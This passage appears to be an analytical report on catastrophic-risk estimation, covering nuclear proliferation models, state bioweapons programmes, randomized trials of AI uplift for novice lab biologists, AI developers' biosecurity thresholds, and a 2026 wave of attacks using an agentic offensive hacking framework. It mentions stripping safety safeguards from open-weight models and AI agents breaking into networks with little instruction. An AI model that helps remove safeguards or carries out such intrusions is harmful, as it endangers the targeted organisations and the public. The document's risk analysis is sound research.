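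Waltz, the best known of them, argues that leaders go to war when they think they can win with losses they can bear, and that the prospect of nuclear retaliation removes that hope. In his view, a small force is enough to deter an attack if part of it would survive a first strike, so a new nuclear state need not match its rival's arsenal.

*Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war* (Intriligator and Brito, 1981) gave the optimists a formal argument. More possessors mean more states that could start a nuclear war, but each may become more cautious, because an attacker that had used up its weapons on one enemy would be exposed to every nuclear power that had stayed out of the fight. Suppose each of five possessors has a 1% chance per year of starting a war, for a combined hazard of 0.05 per year. If the number of possessors rises to ten and each one's chance drops to 0.4%, the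 hazard falls to 0.04. If each one's chance drops only to 0.7%, the hazard rises to 0.07. Doubling the number of possessors therefore lowers the hazard only if each one's chance of starting a war falls by more than half.

In *Proliferation and the Probability of War*, the economists Brito and Intriligator (1996) later used this point against the whole formal debate, including their own part in it. They argue that a model has to predict how much more or less likely individual states become to attack, not only whether the likelihood rises or falls, and that most models in economics and political science can't do this.

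In *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982) assume that a conflict between two states may turn nuclear if only one has the bomb, but is unlikely to if both do, because each fears retaliation. If n of N states have the bomb, there are n(N − n) pairs in which only one side has it. As more states acquire the bomb, that number rises until half of them have it, then falls to zero when all of them do.

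If the danger lies in wars between nuclear powers, pessimists can also count pairs of possessors. With n possessors there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, a number that grows faster than n. The table applies each assumption to a rise from five possessors to ten.

| What adds to the risk | With 5 | With 10 | Change | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each possessor, at a constant rate | 5 | 10 | 2-fold | 1 |
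| Each pair of possessors | 10 | 45 | 4.5-fold | 2.2 |
| Each pair with one side armed, among 195 states | 950 | 1,850 | 1.9-fold | 0.96 |
| Each pair with one side armed, among 12 rivals | 35 | 20 | 43% lower | −0.8 |
| Each possessor, at a rate that drops from 1% to 0.4% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 20% lower | −0.3 |

Bueno de Mesquita and Riker's model gives much less support for proliferation in the real world than it first appears to. With 195 states, the risk peaks at about 98 nuclear-armed states, so every plausible increase from the current nine raises the risk almost in proportion. In the model, proliferation reduces risk only within a small group of rivals, most of whom already have the bomb.

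Counting every pair of nuclear-armed states overstates the risk, because it includes pairs such as Britain and France, which nobody expects to fight. Today's nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, of which perhaps a quarter are seriously hostile. The risk added by a tenth state therefore depends on how many enemies it has among the nine.

Berkowitz (1985), in *Proliferation, Deterrence, and the Likelihood of Nuclear War*, concludes that optimists and pessimists can each be right, depending on how well nuclear powers deter one another. In the group of 12 rivals, going from five possessors to ten leaves 15 fewer pairs with one side armed and 35 more with both sides armed. The total risk falls if a nuclear war is less than 43% as likely in a pair with two possessors as in a pair with one, and rises if it is more likely than that, but nobody has measured this ratio.

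### Organisations that fail

The political scientist Scott Sagan disputes the optimistic models' assumption that states behave like rational individuals. The large organisations that run nuclear arsenals follow routines, protect their own interests and hide their mistakes. Sagan argues that stable deterrence requires states to refrain from preventive war while a rival is arming, build forces that can survive an attack, and prevent accidental or unauthorised use. Military officers may fall short on all three without close civilian control. New nuclear states may be especially prone to such failures because some have military governments, or rulers who fear a coup and promote officers for loyalty instead of competence.

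Sagan's best examples come from the United States, an experienced nuclear power. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off a different alarm, and pilots ran to interceptors carrying nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun.

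If new possessors control their weapons less well than existing ones, the risk grows faster than the number of possessors. The same would be true of laboratories if new ones were less careful. Brito and Intriligator agree that accident or other inadvertent behaviour is probably the dominant factor, so restraint among careful leaders is less reassuring.

The risk of a nuclear accident may depend more on how many weapons exist and how many are on high alert than on how many states own them. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. A tenth nuclear state with 50 warheads in storage would increase the world's total by 0.4%. Between the mid-1980s and 2026, the number of nuclear states rose from eight to nine, which by itself would suggest that the danger had grown, but the number of warheads fell from around 70,000 to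 about 12,000.

### Tests against the record of wars

Victor Asal and Kyle Beardsley (2007), in *Proliferation and International Crisis Behavior*, found that violence in international crises was less severe when more of the participants had nuclear weapons, and that the likelihood of war kept falling as the number of nuclear participants rose. Their design leaves out disputes that never became crises. If nuclear powers are more willing to start confrontations, crises could become more frequent even if each one is safer.

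*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) compared pairs of states year by year over more than a century. War was far less likely when both states had nuclear weapons, but more likely when only one did. Pairs of nuclear states also took more risks in smaller clashes. This pattern is called the "stability-instability paradox". If neither side expects a dispute to end in nuclear war, both may feel free to fight on a small scale.

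Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, point out that the earlier work implies pairs of nuclear states are about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war, a larger effect than any in social science. Such estimates typically appear when a small group contains no events, because standard methods can then estimate the risk as almost zero. Using methods they considered more suitable, Bell and Miller found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to go to war. Pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but not more war, apparently because a newly armed state pursues wider interests and so faces more opponents.

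Their result doesn't show that deterrence fails, because the record is short. By 2000, pairs of nuclear states had accumulated only about 900 pair-years. If an ordinary pair of states fights a war once in 5,000 years, the chance of no war in 900 pair-years would be 84% even if nuclear weapons had no effect. Several nuclear pairs are bitter rivals, so their peace is somewhat stronger evidence for deterrence than this figure suggests, but India and Pakistan did fight over Kargil in 1999. States also seek nuclear weapons because they expect conflict, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the weapons from that of the rivalry. All three studies also measure conventional conflict, but the catastrophe at issue is nuclear war, which has not happened since 1945.

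### No nuclear war since 1945

If the yearly risk of a nuclear attack has been constant, 81 years without one imply, with 95% confidence, that it is below 3.7%. If each nuclear-armed state adds the same risk, the record covers about 540 state-years, and the upper limit for today's nine states is 5% a year. If each pair of these states adds the same risk, the record covers about 1,770 pair-years, and the upper limit for today's 36 pairs is 6% a year. The record rules out very high risks, but it doesn't establish whether the risk grows with the number of nuclear-armed states, the number of pairs or neither.

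The cryptographer Martin Hellman compares each year without nuclear war to a coin toss that came up tails. He argues that we can learn more by also looking at how the coin landed, because some tosses nearly came up heads. Researchers have catalogued 60 incidents since 1945 that might have led to nuclear war. In November 1979, a training exercise loaded into a US warning computer looked like a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm.

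If each of the 60 incidents had a 1% chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them was 55%. At 5% each, it was under 5%. Counting incidents isn't enough to tighten the yearly limit, because that also requires judging how close each one came to war. Optimists can cite the 60 incidents as evidence that the safeguards work, while pessimists can argue that they worked by luck.

Most of the well-known cases involve the United States or the Soviet Union. That fits the view that large forces on alert cause most of the danger, but those two countries have also disclosed more than the newer possessors. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile without a warhead into Pakistan, killing nobody. The accident became public because the missile crossed a border.

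### Biological programmes

Biological programmes are harder to count, because they need no uranium and can look like medical research. Official documents and admissions confirm offensive programmes in at least nine states: Canada, France, Germany, Iraq, Japan, South Africa, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. In 1989 the director of the CIA said that at least ten countries were working on biological weapons. In recent years the US State Department has accused Russia and North Korea of running programmes, which both deny. Only Japan has used biological weapons on a large scale in war, in China before and during the Second World War. States have therefore shown restraint with these weapons too, although the 1972 treaty banning them provides for no inspectors.

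The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme to tens of thousands of employees at dozens of sites. Western governments learned the programme's true size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The programme could produce weapons on an industrial scale, but the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas found that its long effort to engineer new ones gave the armed forces little they could use. The programme's known victims were Soviet citizens, including more than 60 who died after a leak from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979.

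Iraq's biological weapons programme was far smaller. Iraq restarted it in the mid-1980s and had filled about 180 bombs and missile warheads by the 1991 Gulf War. UN inspectors later judged them crude, and Iraq never used them. Even with oil money and several years of work, the government had not built a weapon that could reliably kill on a vast scale.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) explains why spending achieved so little. Much of the skill in biology is tacit: people learn it by doing the work and can't fully write it down. A programme therefore depends on experienced teams that stay together and discuss their failures openly. Secrecy makes this harder because it divides staff into groups that aren't allowed to talk to one another. Dictatorship also makes it harder, because scientists who fear punishment hide bad results. When the Soviet Union opened a new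 plant in Kazakhstan, specialists from older sites had to come and help because written instructions were not enough. Aum Shinrikyo, which had money but few experienced people, fits the same pattern.

*Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge: knowledge that people could write down but haven't, physical skill that takes practice, and collective knowledge that arises when experts from different fields work together. It illustrates the importance of such knowledge with teams of students who compete to engineer organisms. One student hoped to do some laboratory work but gave up after a few weeks because there wasn't time to learn the basics, and the team split into specialists. The paper also compares synthetic biology with aircraft manufacture, where standard parts have not enabled the public to build airliners.

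The political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye had already given the main reply in 2009, when they called synthetic biology a "sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge" because the field aims to replace craft with standard parts and procedures. Jefferson and colleagues answered that even professional laboratories were still struggling at every stage, but they were writing in 2014, before AI assistants existed. An assistant could most easily supply knowledge that nobody has bothered to write down. It might also stand in for some missing colleagues, though it can't practise a manual skill for the user.

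The history supports a limited version of Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. The United States had a working biological arsenal when President Nixon renounced it in 1969, so a well-run state programme could overcome the barrier in under three decades without the newer methods. For states with that much time, restraint has mattered at least as much as difficulty. The barrier matters more for poorly run state programmes and small groups. If it disappeared, many more states could become capable of making biological weapons without hiring anyone.

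### AI and hidden nuclear programmes

AI might weaken the same barrier in nuclear programmes and help states to hide them. Allison and Herzog model the result as a race between concealment and detection. An index of how well states can hide a weapons programme starts at 20 and rises along an S-shaped curve towards 120, because commercial demand keeps improving the AI and manufacturing tools involved. An index of how well inspectors and intelligence agencies can find a programme starts at 50 and rises in jumps, because governments have usually improved detection only after a crisis. With normal investment it gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 in year 7. The gap, concealment minus detection, determines the chance that a programme is found:

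detection probability = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

The share of programmes that inspectors find falls sharply, from 98% when detection is ten points ahead of concealment to 12% when it is ten points behind. The worldwide attempt rate is assumed to be 0.05 a year, based on ten capable states that each have a 0.5% chance of making an attempt in a given year. R, the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years, is the sum of each year's attempt rate multiplied by that year's chance of escaping detection.

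Because detection fails so abruptly, R is roughly 0.045 times the number of years in which concealment leads. Concealment takes the lead after 6.3 years if its tools double about every three years, after 4.4 years if they double about every two, and after 1.1 years if they double every seven months, as some AI abilities were doing in 2025. For these three cases, the approximation gives R values of 0.17, 0.25 and 0.40, almost exactly the published results.

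Allison and Herzog then vary two assumptions. In one variant, governments invest heavily in detection, which improves by 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6 and becomes more precise. In the other, states are opportunistic, and the attempt rate rises towards four times its normal level once concealment is far ahead of detection.

| Concealment tools double in about | Normal case | Heavy investment in detection | Opportunistic states | Both |
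|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.17 (16%) | 0.003 (0.3%) | 0.17 (16%) | 0.003 (0.3%) |
| 2 years | 0.26 (23%) | 0.13 (12%) | 0.36 (30%) | 0.13 (12%) |
| 7 months | 0.40 (33%) | 0.39 (32%) | 1.44 (76%) | 0.90 (59%) |

*Expected undetected attempts in ten years, with the probability of at least one in brackets.*

R is a count, like the hazard. Allison and Herzog call it a probability when they introduce it, but a probability can't be 1.44, and they correctly convert R to a probability of 76%. An undetected attempt also may not produce a bomb. If hidden programmes succeeded as often as past ones, about 60% of the time, 1.44 attempts would yield about 0.85 new nuclear powers.

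In this model, R is proportional to the number of capable states. If AI raised that number from 10 to 20, every R in the table would double, and the highest probability would rise from 76% to 94%. Willingness has a larger effect, since opportunism alone raises R from 0.40 to 1.44 in the fastest scenario.

Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure thinking, not as a forecast, and several of its results follow directly from the numbers they chose. Heavy investment in detection fails in the fastest scenario because the detection index stops at 82 while concealment can reach 120. They write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% halves the risk in that scenario, but under their formula it lowers the risk by only 6%. The model also gives inspectors a single chance to find each programme. Inspectors with a 10% chance every year would find 41% of programmes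 that last five years.

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery doubts that AI will help states as much as the model assumes, because earlier nuclear programmes often struggled to absorb new technology. Allison and Herzog reply that commercial AI is so widespread that most states will already have people who can use it. They compare this to Ukraine, where drone racers became the core of the country's military drone operations.

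The model assumes 0.05 attempts a year, a rate checked against four hidden programmes that came to light after 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Two had begun earlier, and the other two amount to 0.06 a year, which is close to the assumed rate. Any undiscovered programme would raise the figure. However, the model assumes that attempts come from ten technologically advanced states, whereas Iraq, Syria and North Korea were not advanced and relied on foreign help and smuggled parts. If AI mainly helps states like these, a count of the most capable countries will miss the ones most likely to try.

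## Trials of whether AI gives novices dangerous laboratory skills

If AI can supply missing expertise, it could make far more people capable of a biological attack. Researchers measure this effect, called uplift, in randomized trials by having some volunteers work with AI and others without it, then comparing the share of each group that completes a task. If 2% succeed without AI and 3% succeed with it, AI would enable 10,000 more people to do the task in a population of a million similar people.

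A trial like this measures only one part of the hazard. It can't estimate the attempt rate, because the volunteers intend no harm. It also can't measure whether a real attacker could get equipment, how much damage they would do or how long they would persist, because the researchers provide the laboratory and materials, choose harmless organisms and stop on a fixed date.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

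*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind at the time. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to have the internet plus the leading mid-2025 AI models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

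All participants had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. They then worked alone for eight weeks, four hours a day, in a fully equipped laboratory. They knew the goal of each task but had to find the method themselves, and they could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

Three core tasks represented the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The virus used in the trial was harmless and couldn't reproduce by itself. The main outcome was the share of people who completed all three tasks, which was 5.2% of AI users (four of 77) and 6.6% of the others (five of 76). The difference was not significant. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the results for each task, including a warm-up and a final measuring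 exercise, in its summary *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

AI probably helped a little. The largest gap was in growing cells, where AI users succeeded about six days sooner on average, though the difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session (80% with AI against 63% without), but Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons, so this result could be due to chance. They also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker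 evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a person who gets far in a task counts at every step along the way. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated a gain of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6.

The results also give a rare measurement of how much the steps of a chain depend on one another. Only people who had grown cells successfully could go on to produce the virus, so anyone who both assembled DNA and produced the virus had completed all the core tasks. If success at these two tasks had been independent, about four of the 153 people would have completed both, but nine did. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a capable minority tends to pass every step.

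### How large an effect the trial could have missed

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the share of people who finished by three quarters or raised it 2.6-fold. Since five people in the internet group succeeded, the difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 13 of the 77 AI users had finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the share who finished from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the share to about 17%.

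The researchers had planned for a much larger effect. Their pilot work suggested that 19% of participants would finish without AI and 40% with it. In a separate survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Their prediction for AI users was clearly too high, since four successes among 77 AI users are hard to reconcile with a true rate above about 13%. But they also expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, and the trial can't rule that out.

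Some of the shortfall came from how people used the models. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Two in five AI users never uploaded a picture, although heavier use didn't predict success at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong answers, which a novice would struggle to recognise. By the end, AI users thought the models had been less helpful than they did in the second week, while people without AI had become more convinced that it would have helped. The volunteers had 156 hours in the laboratory, whereas a determined attacker could spend a year learning to use AI well.

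In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or join the stages into a single project, and the researchers had simplified the DNA task. Applying the internet group's 6.6% to 20 million science graduates would give 1.3 million people who could finish a set of exercises, but finishing them would not make someone a capable actor.

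### Why computer tests show larger gains

The first trials tested planning on paper. In a trial published in 2024 by RAND, an American research institute, teams wrote attack plans with or without the chatbots of 2023. AI made no significant difference to how workable the plans were. OpenAI's exercise with 100 people, which Walsh used in his model of a risk chain, had a similar result. Those chatbots are long out of date. The few tests in real laboratories before Hong's were short or involved ten people or fewer.

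More recent computer tests have found large gains. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology problems from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On several of the tests, novices with AI did better than trained experts, according to Scale Labs, which ran the study with the biosecurity group SecureBio and researchers from Oxford and Berkeley. The exception to these gains was a long virology exercise, where people without AI scored slightly higher (0.58 against 0.53), though the difference was not significant.

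If AI had improved the odds as much in Hong's laboratory, about 17 of the 77 AI users would have completed the core tasks, instead of four. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls these two trials the most rigorous attempts so far to bring empirical evidence to the debate. The difference between their results makes sense because a novice can pass a well-framed test question to the model and copy the answer, so the score mostly reflects the quality of the model's answers. In a laboratory, the novice has to work out what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong and then carry out the procedure by hand. The number of capable actors depends on laboratory performance, and computer tests can greatly overstate how much AI increases that number.

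### How much newer models may have changed

Most of the models in Hong's trial date from the first half of 2025, and several generations have followed. The results for the DNA task are probably the most out of date, because much of its difficulty lay in analysing sequences on a computer. Fourteen of the 77 AI users produced the virus, but only four of them also completed the DNA task. If a model had enabled everyone to complete the DNA task and changed nothing else, 14 would have finished instead of four. Producing the virus would then have been the limiting step, and better AI advice may help less with that.

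Safety filters keep many people from using the newest models in this way, but users of open-weight models can remove the safeguards. The best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones, so anyone with suitable computers can now run a model that is more capable in general than those in the trial.

Knowledge tests no longer help much in tracking progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 0.58 on a virology test where experts average 0.22. The model's predecessor scored 0.59. The mid-2025 models already beat experts on tests of this kind, yet they gave novices at most a modest advantage in the laboratory.

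### The developers' thresholds

Developers usually have to decide how to release a new model without an eight-week trial. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the rare experts that even a well-funded team would need to develop a new type. The lower threshold therefore mostly concerns the number of capable actors, while the higher one concerns how much a few strong actors could do.

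Anthropic has tended to be cautious in applying the lower threshold. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 covered uplift trials on acquiring biological weapons, among other tests. The company couldn't rule out that the model gave dangerous help, so it released it with stricter safeguards. Models from the same series were later tested in Hong's trial. That trial found no significant gain, but it could easily have missed a doubling, so it doesn't show that the precaution was unnecessary. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. This doesn't mean the company found that graduates can now make such weapons. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes the lower threshold, and that it has "conservatively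 treated" earlier models as if they did.

The tests of Mythos 5.1 suggest that knowledgeable users still get the most from AI. Biology experts gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning that it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Members of Anthropic's scientific staff who were not weapons specialists also used the model to produce plans, which reviewers rated only marginally feasible. The model's answers were too optimistic until someone challenged them, and users who knew how to do that caught more of the errors that others carried forward. In a defensive exercise, however, biologists without training in the relevant specialty did nearly as well as specialists when both groups had AI and an expert in using it.

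Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and judged that it had not crossed the higher threshold either. The public gets the same model under the name Fable, with strong biology safeguards, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the judgement but doubts the method. In Anthropic's tests, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 for teams that used Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz asks what score would have been high enough to cross the threshold. Each new model does a little better than the last, and Mowshowitz is not convinced that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in capability.

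The threshold models are a good reason for that doubt, because an average score across many skills could keep rising smoothly even when a single advance removed the hardest step. Tests aimed at that step would give better warning. Anthropic names the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold, including a lack of original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only experts would catch. A sudden improvement in any of these would be more informative than another small rise in the overall score.

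### Many graduates or a few specialists

Even if AI makes only a small share of novices capable, it can add many capable people, because there are so many novices. Suppose the world has 150,000 specialists, of whom 20%, or 30,000, could carry out a catastrophic attack, and AI raises that share to 60%, adding 60,000 people. Suppose there are also 20 million science graduates outside the field, none of whom could do it before, and AI makes 0.5% of them capable, adding 100,000 people. The total rises from 30,000 to 190,000, and most of the increase comes from the non-specialists.

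A trial the size of Hong's could not detect such a gain, because 0.5% of 77 people amounts to only about 0.4 extra successes on average. Even if nobody succeeded without AI, detecting the gain reliably would take well over a thousand volunteers in each group. A trial of Hong's size could therefore find no significant difference even if AI increased the number of capable people sixfold.

This count gives the same weight to everyone who passes the requirement. If a newly capable graduate's attempt were a tenth as likely to succeed as a specialist's, and people in both groups tried equally often, the 100,000 graduates would add as much risk as 10,000 specialists. The 60,000 new specialists would then add six times as much risk as the graduates. A yearly risk estimate therefore needs separate attempt rates and success probabilities for the two groups, which uplift trials don't measure.

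In September 2026, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This is a little evidence about who attempts misuse, and a reason to study scientists as well as novices, but it doesn't establish what the scientists intended. Scientists may also be easier to notice than novices because they ask more advanced questions.

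## Cyberattacks after AI agents became widely available

Cyberattacks give some evidence of what people do with a dangerous capability, which laboratory trials can't show. In 2026, software that lets an AI model carry out much of a break-in by itself became free to download, and people used it against real targets. This is the only case so far in which a harmful AI capability has visibly spread to many people and attempts are frequent enough to tally.

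Security agencies call these tools agentic offensive frameworks. The user sets a goal, and an AI model plans the steps, carries them out and adjusts to the results, often against many targets at once. They were meant for testers who look for weaknesses with the owner's permission. The best known, ARTEX, came out in July 2026, and attackers began using it within weeks, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). In the attacks documented so far, people still chose the targets and supervised.

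### What the authorities reported

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Johnson (2026), *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October (Skinner (2026), *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI did not say how many incidents there had been. The US cyber defence agency, CISA, said it had responded to "numerous" incidents, but did not distinguish attempted break-ins from successful ones.

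Japan has better figures because companies there must report a breach of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives the privacy regulator's totals, which convert to the daily rates below.

| Period | Reported breaches | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to June 2026 | under 200 a month | under 6.6 |
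| April to September 2026 | 1,264 | 6.9 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

The October rate was about eight times the spring rate and 15 times the previous fiscal year's. Sixteen days is a short period, but a separate count suggests that the surge continued. MM Research Institute found that 666 million records leaked in the first 11 months of 2026, 460 million of them in October and November (Jiji Press, *Data Breaches after Cyberattacks on Companies Soar in Japan*, 2026). The daily average rose from 0.75 million records in January through September to about 7.5 million in October and November.

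### New attackers, busier attackers or more reports

The number of reports depends on how many attackers there are, how many organisations each one attacks, how often an attack succeeds and how often companies report the successful ones. An eightfold rise could mean eight times as many attackers, or twice as many attackers who each attack twice as many organisations and succeed twice as often. The elasticity would appear to be 3 if the number of attackers doubled and about 0.5 if it rose 80-fold. Even an elasticity of 3 wouldn't show that newcomers made one another more dangerous, because the same tools also helped existing attackers.

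Researchers have counted the ARTEX control panels visible on the open internet, but there is no count of the attackers. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that fewer than ten new panels appeared each week in August. The developer withdrew the code on 8 October, but copies kept circulating, and 900 to 1,300 new panels then appeared each week. The total reached 8,427 by 24 November.

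This count overstates the number of attackers, because many panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers, and a panel that moves to a new server is counted twice. The median panel stayed up for eight days, so someone who moved that often after 8 October would appear about six times. But moves can't explain most of the growth, because about 4,200 panels were online in the final week alone. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, reported a much lower count of 1,465 in early November. At least a tenth of the copies found then were running alongside other malicious tools (TechRadar, *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*).

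ARTEX also spread too late to explain much of Japan's surge. Only 831 panels had appeared before the developer withdrew the code. Companies report a breach some days after discovering it, and attackers may have been inside for longer, so many of the breaches reported by 16 October probably began before most of these copies existed. Other frameworks were already in use.

There is stronger evidence that existing attackers did more. Microsoft said that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX in a campaign that tried to break into the cloud accounts of more than 2,250 organisations. In several cases the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. The security company CrowdStrike says it is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly delegate decisions to AI. Groups like these could already break into networks, so their use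 of AI increases the number of attempts but not the number of capable actors.

The NCSC said that a typical attacker could already get everything the agents' tools offer (Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*), but this is little evidence of how the tools affect people who were not attackers before. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, someone gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions, and it found a way in within 90 minutes. Either a novice or an expert in a hurry could have written those instructions.

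Some of the rise may come from several companies reporting the same attack. When attackers break into a cloud provider, each affected client may have to file a report. If 600 of Japan's 830 reports came from 30 attacks on providers with 20 affected clients each, there would have been 260 separate attacks, or 16 a day. That is about 2.5 times the spring rate if each spring report was a separate attack. A change in the law is a less likely explanation because Japan has required these reports since 2022. Publicity, however, may have led companies to look harder for breaches they had missed.

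Part of the rise may also be specific to Japan. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* attributes it to AI's command of Japanese, a language that had made the country's companies difficult targets for foreign hackers. The language barrier had protected every Japanese company, so its removal could produce a sudden jump in attacks that other countries would not see.

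Busier existing attackers and shared providers probably account for more of the early rise than newcomers do. Newcomers may matter more in later figures, since most copies of ARTEX appeared after the Japanese data end.

### Attempts, breaches and severe harm

Most attempts fail, and most breaches are small. CrowdStrike found that another China-based group, Vapor Panda, used ARTEX to target more than 200 organisations in October and planted malware at nine of them, or under 5%. In Japan, 22 of the 830 reported breaches affected more than a million people, and four of those affected more than 10 million. One breach at Arara, a company that delivers email for other firms, exposed 81 million addresses, or 12% of all the records in MM Research's count for the year. As with terrorist attacks, a few events account for much of the total harm, and the size of the largest breaches depends on how much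 data one company holds for others.

The number of leaked records is a poor measure of losses. Stealing an email address does less damage than closing a hospital for a day, and the Japanese counts don't include money lost or services interrupted. They show that breaches became much more common, but not that severe harm rose at the same rate.

According to the NCSC, the attackers used no new weaknesses, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The attacks were also noisy, which makes them easier to detect, although future tools may be quieter. But the NCSC notes that an organisation's security mistake that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes.

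When the NCSC launched its annual review on 3 November, officials pointed to a surge in newly discovered flaws, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation (Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported the marked rise in attacks since September. These statements seem to conflict, but both could be true if attackers were mostly using old weaknesses while AI was uncovering new ones, or if victims reported attacks late. In either case, the attacks of autumn 2026 may not yet reflect the new flaws.

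### Repairs and the failures they cause

Defenders have also been using AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in its software in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Across the industry, researchers and companies disclosed 100,000 flaws in 2026, and attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about one in 73. The number of open flaws is therefore a poor guide to the number of attacks, and defenders who can tell which flaws attackers will use need to fix only a small fraction urgently.

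These figures count the fixes that software makers have released, but don't show how quickly customers install them, which matters more for safety. Installing them too quickly is also dangerous, because emergency fixes often go into essential systems within hours, without full testing. If one fix in 1,000 caused an outage at some large organisation, 60 fixes a month would cause an outage about every 17 months, while 1,200 would cause more than one a month.

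The rush to fix flaws discovered by AI may have caused some outages in November. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that an internal network at the US National Security Agency (NSA) failed on 17 November, and that the director of national intelligence attributed the failure to urgent security repairs. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US aviation authority also had serious outages that month. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that attackers had caused the outages or that they were linked. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a defect in a network fix from the summer, so the rush to fix AI-discovered flaws can't be blamed for all of them.

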